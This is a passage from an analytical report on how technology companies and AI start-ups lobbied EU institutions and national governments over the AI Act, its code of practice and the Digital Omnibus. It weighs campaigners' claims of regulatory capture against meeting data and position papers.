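None of these counts includes lobbying of national governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council. A company's meeting with a minister in Paris or Berlin, for example, appears in neither LobbyFacts nor Integrity Watch EU. This is a serious gap for the AI Act, because in the autumn of 2023 France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory describes how companies lobbied member states, partly by sending them position papers.

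The counts in "Byte by byte" also end before the negotiations did, because Parltrack copied its data about two months before the negotiators reached their deal. In 2023 the Commission's lists also did not include meetings with directors or heads of unit, although these officials do much of the detailed work on a law.

The current rules still leave gaps. Commission managers do not have to list spontaneous meetings, meetings with public authorities, including foreign ones, or meetings where an outsider provides facts or expertise that the Commission specifically requested. The exemption for foreign authorities matters here because the US government also pressed for changes to the AI Act. Officials below head of unit do not have to publish their meetings, and the lists do not include phone calls or emails.

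In the 2023 data, published meetings have a subject line but no account of the conversation. Corporate Europe Observatory learned a little about what was said by asking people who were there. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, recalled that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT, assured her that it was doing all it could to make AI safe and asked for "flexibility". Microsoft's staff had argued for voluntary commitments. Campaigners could not get such details from MEPs through access-to-documents requests, because MEPs are not subject to them, but they did use this method to obtain the minutes of a March 2023 meeting between Microsoft and the Commission.

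Since January 2025, the Commission has required commissioners, their cabinets and all managers to publish minutes of their meetings with lobbyists within two weeks, including the main points raised and the positions expressed. Reporters covering the Digital Omnibus can therefore check what a company asked for in a listed meeting, which was rarely possible when the EU was writing the AI Act.

### From access to influence

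Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that privileged access had helped Big Tech largely prevent requirements for foundation models. The timing gives this some support. In March 2023, when the number of meetings peaked, Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June, Parliament had dropped the idea and adopted lighter duties for foundation models.

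But a proposal of this kind brings lobbyists to Parliament whether or not they succeed. Some MEPs also opposed it. Axel Voss, a German EPP member, said that it would make many activities high-risk "that are not risky at all". The June text was milder than the March proposal but stricter on these models than the Commission's original draft, so whether the lobbying looks successful depends on which earlier version one compares it with.

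Companies also have an ordinary reason to get more meetings. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) says that commissioners meet lobbyists to let them "present their views on decisions that may affect them" and to bring in outside expertise. AI developers would have to comply with the new rules, and they know things about their models that officials do not, so an official who never spoke to them might write a rule that nobody could follow.

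The Commission's reasoning justifies many meetings with industry, but a ratio of seven to one is harder to justify. The AI Act also affects people whom an automated system might turn down for a job or a loan, so the same reasoning supports meeting the groups that represent them. The number of registered organisations does not explain the imbalance either. Companies and business associations make up just under half of them but had about two-thirds of the Commission meetings in the 2025 analysis, while NGOs make up over a quarter and had 16%. The lists include only meetings that took place, so they do not show whether officials turned NGOs away or NGOs asked less often, perhaps because they had fewer staff.

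The imbalance is older than the AI Act. Kergueno (2018), in *It's always sunny in Silicon Valley*, analysed 4,342 Commission meetings on digital policy over four years and found a stronger tilt towards corporate lobbyists than in any other policy area. In 2021 Corporate Europe Observatory counted 270 high-level meetings since November 2019, 75% of them with industry. Yet the group describes the same parliamentary term as one of "unprecedented digital rule-making", and several laws passed that industry had lobbied against. Those laws might have been stricter if industry had had less access, but the meeting data are not enough to tell.

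A count also gives every meeting equal weight, whoever the lobbyist meets. Marinescu reported that the three MEPs who met the five companies most often in early 2025 all belonged to the EPP, and one of them, Aura Salla, had been a lobbyist for Meta. If a company mostly meets politicians who already agree with it, the meetings may not change anyone's mind, but they can still affect a law by helping those politicians prepare amendments.

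In one case the campaigners themselves studied, the most visible lobbyists were probably not the most important. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, examines the Digital Omnibus's proposal to loosen data protection rules on decisions made entirely by computer. Technology companies stood to gain and had complained about the existing rules, but the campaigners thought the decisive pressure had come mainly from insurers, whom the count of Big Tech's meetings does not cover.

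## Lobbying documents and the claim of regulatory capture

A company's position papers, unlike its lobby budget or list of meetings, show what it asked for, so anyone can compare its requests with the law. LobbyFacts does not collect these papers, so journalists and campaigners looked for them in consultation replies and national lobby registers, or filed access-to-documents requests. Corporate Europe Observatory relied on such documents in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), where it argued that technology companies had already reduced the AI Act's safety obligations and won exemptions for some of their main products.

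### OpenAI's white paper

In June 2023 the US magazine TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, toured world capitals calling for AI regulation. The article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), used documents the Commission had released in response to freedom of information requests. They included records of two meetings and a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022, about two months before it launched ChatGPT. TIME published the white paper in full.

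OpenAI was mainly worried about the high-risk category, which brings duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. It argued that GPT-3, the precursor of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work, saying that rules on labelling AI-generated content were enough. It wanted exemptions for minor tasks in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person would then check. It also wanted the rules to let developers make urgent safety updates before a long official assessment.

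Perrigo compared these requests with the text that Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. He called this text "final" in several places, but it was Parliament's negotiating position, and substantive talks with the Council had not yet begun. Most of the matches he found remained in the law as adopted.

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's position, June 2023 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
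|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems not high-risk by default | Met, with lighter duties for foundation models | Met, with separate duties for general-purpose AI models |
| No high-risk label for output that could pass for human work | Met | Met; Article 50 requires labelling instead |
| Exemptions for minor tasks in employment and education | Largely met, through a general exemption | Largely met; Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those doing preparatory work |
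| Quick safety updates without a new assessment | No match reported | Substantial changes to a high-risk system still need a new assessment |

Sarah Chander of the campaign network European Digital Rights told TIME, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI did not dispute the documents. A spokesperson said that policymakers had asked for the overview, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI. OpenAI also said it had supported making foundation models a separate category.

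That category was less favourable to OpenAI than the table suggests. The adopted Act puts extra duties on models trained with computing power above a set threshold. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only model above it in March 2024. More models have passed the threshold since.

### What Google, Microsoft and Meta asked for

During the trilogues, the three companies sent position papers to national governments. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained them from the Swedish government for "Byte by byte" and published them in full. The papers show some of the lobbying in the Council, which the published meetings do not cover at all.

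Meta's submission was 134 pages long and copied the format of the negotiators' working document, with columns for the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council. In the fourth column, where the negotiators would put their draft agreement, Meta proposed its own wording for dozens of articles and gave its reasons. A researcher could count how many of these suggestions reached the final law, but "Byte by byte" was published too early to include such a count.

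All three companies opposed Parliament's plan to make developers disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Microsoft called it "disproportionate and burdensome". Article 53 of the adopted Act still requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Microsoft also wanted to limit transparency rules to images, audio and video, and Google wanted to limit them to deepfakes. Either change would have left out chatbots' written answers, but Article 50 also covers text.

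Microsoft got more of what it wanted on outside checks. It had asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts, and the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them without requiring them to use outside testers. Microsoft also preferred the term "energy efficiency" to "environmental impact". The Act requires most developers to document their models' energy use, which is closer to Microsoft's version than to Parliament's.

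This mixed record does not support the claim in "Byte by byte" that Big Tech had "largely succeeded" in preventing requirements for foundation models. The claim was also premature, since the report appeared in November 2023 and described the issue as still "under heated political discussion". The deal of 9 December then put binding duties on these models.

A weaker version of the claim is accurate. Parliament had wanted every developer of a foundation model to deal with foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The adopted Act requires this only for the most powerful models. Corporate Europe Observatory later wrote that negotiators deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations and kept "a set of transparency rules" for ordinary models. That summary is much closer to the text, but in a press release the same week the group went further and described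 general-purpose AI as "largely exempted from the rules".

### Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha

In a March 2024 report written with LobbyControl and the French group Observatoire des Multinationales, Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that two start-ups, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had "tipped the scales". According to the report, they won over their national governments, which then pressed the rest of the EU to relax the rules. The report drew on Aleph Alpha's lobby papers, meetings with ministers, a German ministry memo and public statements.

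Mistral was just over two months old when its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister and had called for more regulation while in office. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Aleph Alpha's papers argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI and not the models, and the German government took up this argument.

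The most direct evidence of influence came from another French founder, Stanislas Polu of the AI company Dust. After a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron, Polu wrote on Twitter that the state had made an announcement based on something he had said a week earlier. Few lobbyists describe their success so openly, though Polu may have overestimated his part in the announcement.

The report contains no reply from Mistral or Aleph Alpha to the accusations, though it quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calling the final Act "perfectly manageable for us". In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying, but the report offers no document showing that it had.

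In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang (2025) also traces the softening of the Act to European start-ups. Wang follows the negotiations stage by stage and checks rival explanations against drafts, company papers and lobbying records. Wang found that EU lawmakers made no substantial concessions to the large multinational companies before June 2023. They softened the Act in the second half of the year, after the start-ups had become involved. Wang attributes the start-ups' success to their access to national governments, the credibility of their information and a shared interest in European technological independence.

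This conflicts with TIME's account, in which OpenAI had already got much of what it wanted by June. Much of the disagreement is about which of Parliament's changes to count. Parliament had dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose systems as high-risk, which OpenAI's critics saw as a concession. But it had also written new duties for foundation models, which Wang treats as a move towards stricter rules.

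### The code of practice

In April 2025, while experts were still drafting the code of practice for general-purpose models, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*. The two groups had interviewed participants, some anonymously, read confidential lobby papers and compared successive drafts of the code.

They found that developers of AI models had attended dedicated workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, to which about 350 other organisations had no access. At the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool, voted for those they liked and reacted with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the developers.

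The clearest match concerns discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that developers must check for. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for this to become optional, and it did in the third draft. The copyright section changed in the same direction, with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" replacing "due diligence" on third-party datasets. These matches are more persuasive than most because the requests were specific and the changes came in the next draft. However, the comparison stops at the third draft, which came out four months before the final code.

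The Commission did not answer the two groups before publication. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier then told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). In the remarks Kroet quoted, Regnier did not explain how the separate workshops fitted this description. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* also accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access.

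The campaigners also objected that all three consulting firms helping the Commission run the process had ties to model developers. Wavestone, for instance, had helped Microsoft sell its AI assistant to French companies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties did not automatically create a conflict of interest. Wavestone cited its customers' privacy, and the other two firms did not respond. In June 2025 the groups took their complaint to the European Ombudswoman, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

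### The Digital Omnibus

In their January 2026 analysis, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals with the industry's demands, article by article. Many of the demands came from public consultation replies, which any reader can check. Others came from Germany's lobby register and from letters to governments.

On the AI Act, they found three Commission proposals that closely matched lobbyists' requests. The Commission proposed to delay the duties for high-risk systems, as several trade associations had asked. It proposed to let developers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, use sensitive personal data to detect bias, as Google had requested. It also proposed to end the public registration of systems that fall in a high-risk area but that their developers judge harmless. DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, trade associations whose members include the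 largest technology companies, had both asked for this.

The delay became law in July 2026, though not quite in the form companies wanted. DigitalEurope had asked for at least 12 months after the publication of technical standards, while the law sets fixed dates. Meta wanted to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement, but the postponement mainly affects the duties for high-risk AI systems.

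Some of the matches on data protection are looser. Google asked the German government for a rule that would let companies refuse people's requests for their own data when answering took "disproportionate effort". The Commission proposed to let companies refuse when a person abuses the right of access, a change the German government had itself lobbied for. Both changes would help companies refuse requests, but on different grounds.

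Google, Meta and Microsoft did not reply when a non-profit organisation invited them to respond to the analysis, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU: NGOs accuse technology companies*.

### Two meanings of capture

Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Big Tech had "captured" the making of the AI Act, meaning they had weakened the rules. Many others in the AI debate use "regulatory capture" to mean almost the opposite, that large companies seek strict rules, such as licences, because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. This older meaning goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971.

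*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. By that definition, lobbying that leads to a good law is not capture, and neither is a bad law that governments would have passed without the lobbying.

People who fear that regulation will shut out competitors often oppose AI regulation in general. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, warns that hasty rules may expose the public to capture because lawmakers depend on dominant companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture. Some accusers also have commercial interests, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture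 seem self-serving, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A LessWrong forum post calls this tactic "reverse regulatory capture".

OpenAI can be accused both of seeking rules that would hinder competitors and of lobbying for weaker rules. In May 2023 Altman told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems, which could have made it harder for newcomers to compete. Eight months earlier, his company had asked the EU for lighter duties. In the papers from the AI Act negotiations, Google, Microsoft and Meta also asked for fewer or narrower rules. The argument that came closest to an attack on smaller firms was that the burden should fall on companies using a model for a risky purpose, which are often smaller than the model's developer.

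The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 also worried more about weak rules than about barriers to competition, which came up in only three of the 17 interviews. Most of the experts were American, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy, and the researchers warned against making that accusation while debates continued. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to encouraging innovation. Someone who puts innovation first may see the softer AI Act as a sensible compromise, so even complete evidence of lobbying would not settle whether the Act was captured.

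### Why a match does not prove influence

Governments had their own reasons to want what companies asked for. France hoped to build an AI industry around Mistral, and President Macron could see for himself that strict rules might get in the way. In April 2023, before the main campaign against Parliament's rules, officials at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry more "visible" on AI because the subject was getting so much media attention. The start-ups may have changed these governments' minds, or only supplied arguments for a position ministers already liked. In August 2023 the US government also sent European policymakers its own suggested edits.

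On 13 October 2023, Microsoft told governments that the AI Act should cover only the most capable foundation models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory took this as a sign that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the closed talks. If so, Microsoft had adapted its request to an idea negotiators were already considering, and the later match between the request and the Act is weak evidence of its influence. Negotiators kept the tier even though Google asked them to reject it.

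A company that asks for enough changes will get some of them by coincidence. Meta suggested new wording for dozens of articles, so a few matches would prove very little without a count of the requests that failed. The campaigners' comparisons mostly present successful requests. Stronger evidence would be an official's note attributing a change to a company's paper, or unusual wording that appeared in a lobbying document before it appeared in the law.

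Academic research has not filled this gap. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 ways companies can capture regulation and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, some of them published during the trilogues. They say they did not try to measure how far capture occurs. One of their categories, governments "adopting industry framing", would apply equally to a minister whom Mistral had persuaded and to one who already agreed with the company.

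Their results also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from the researchers' own collection on regulatory capture, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters stories found through a systematic search. For the EU, Birhane and colleagues cite documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, and Wei and colleagues cite both that group and Perrigo, so their agreement with the campaigners is not independent confirmation.
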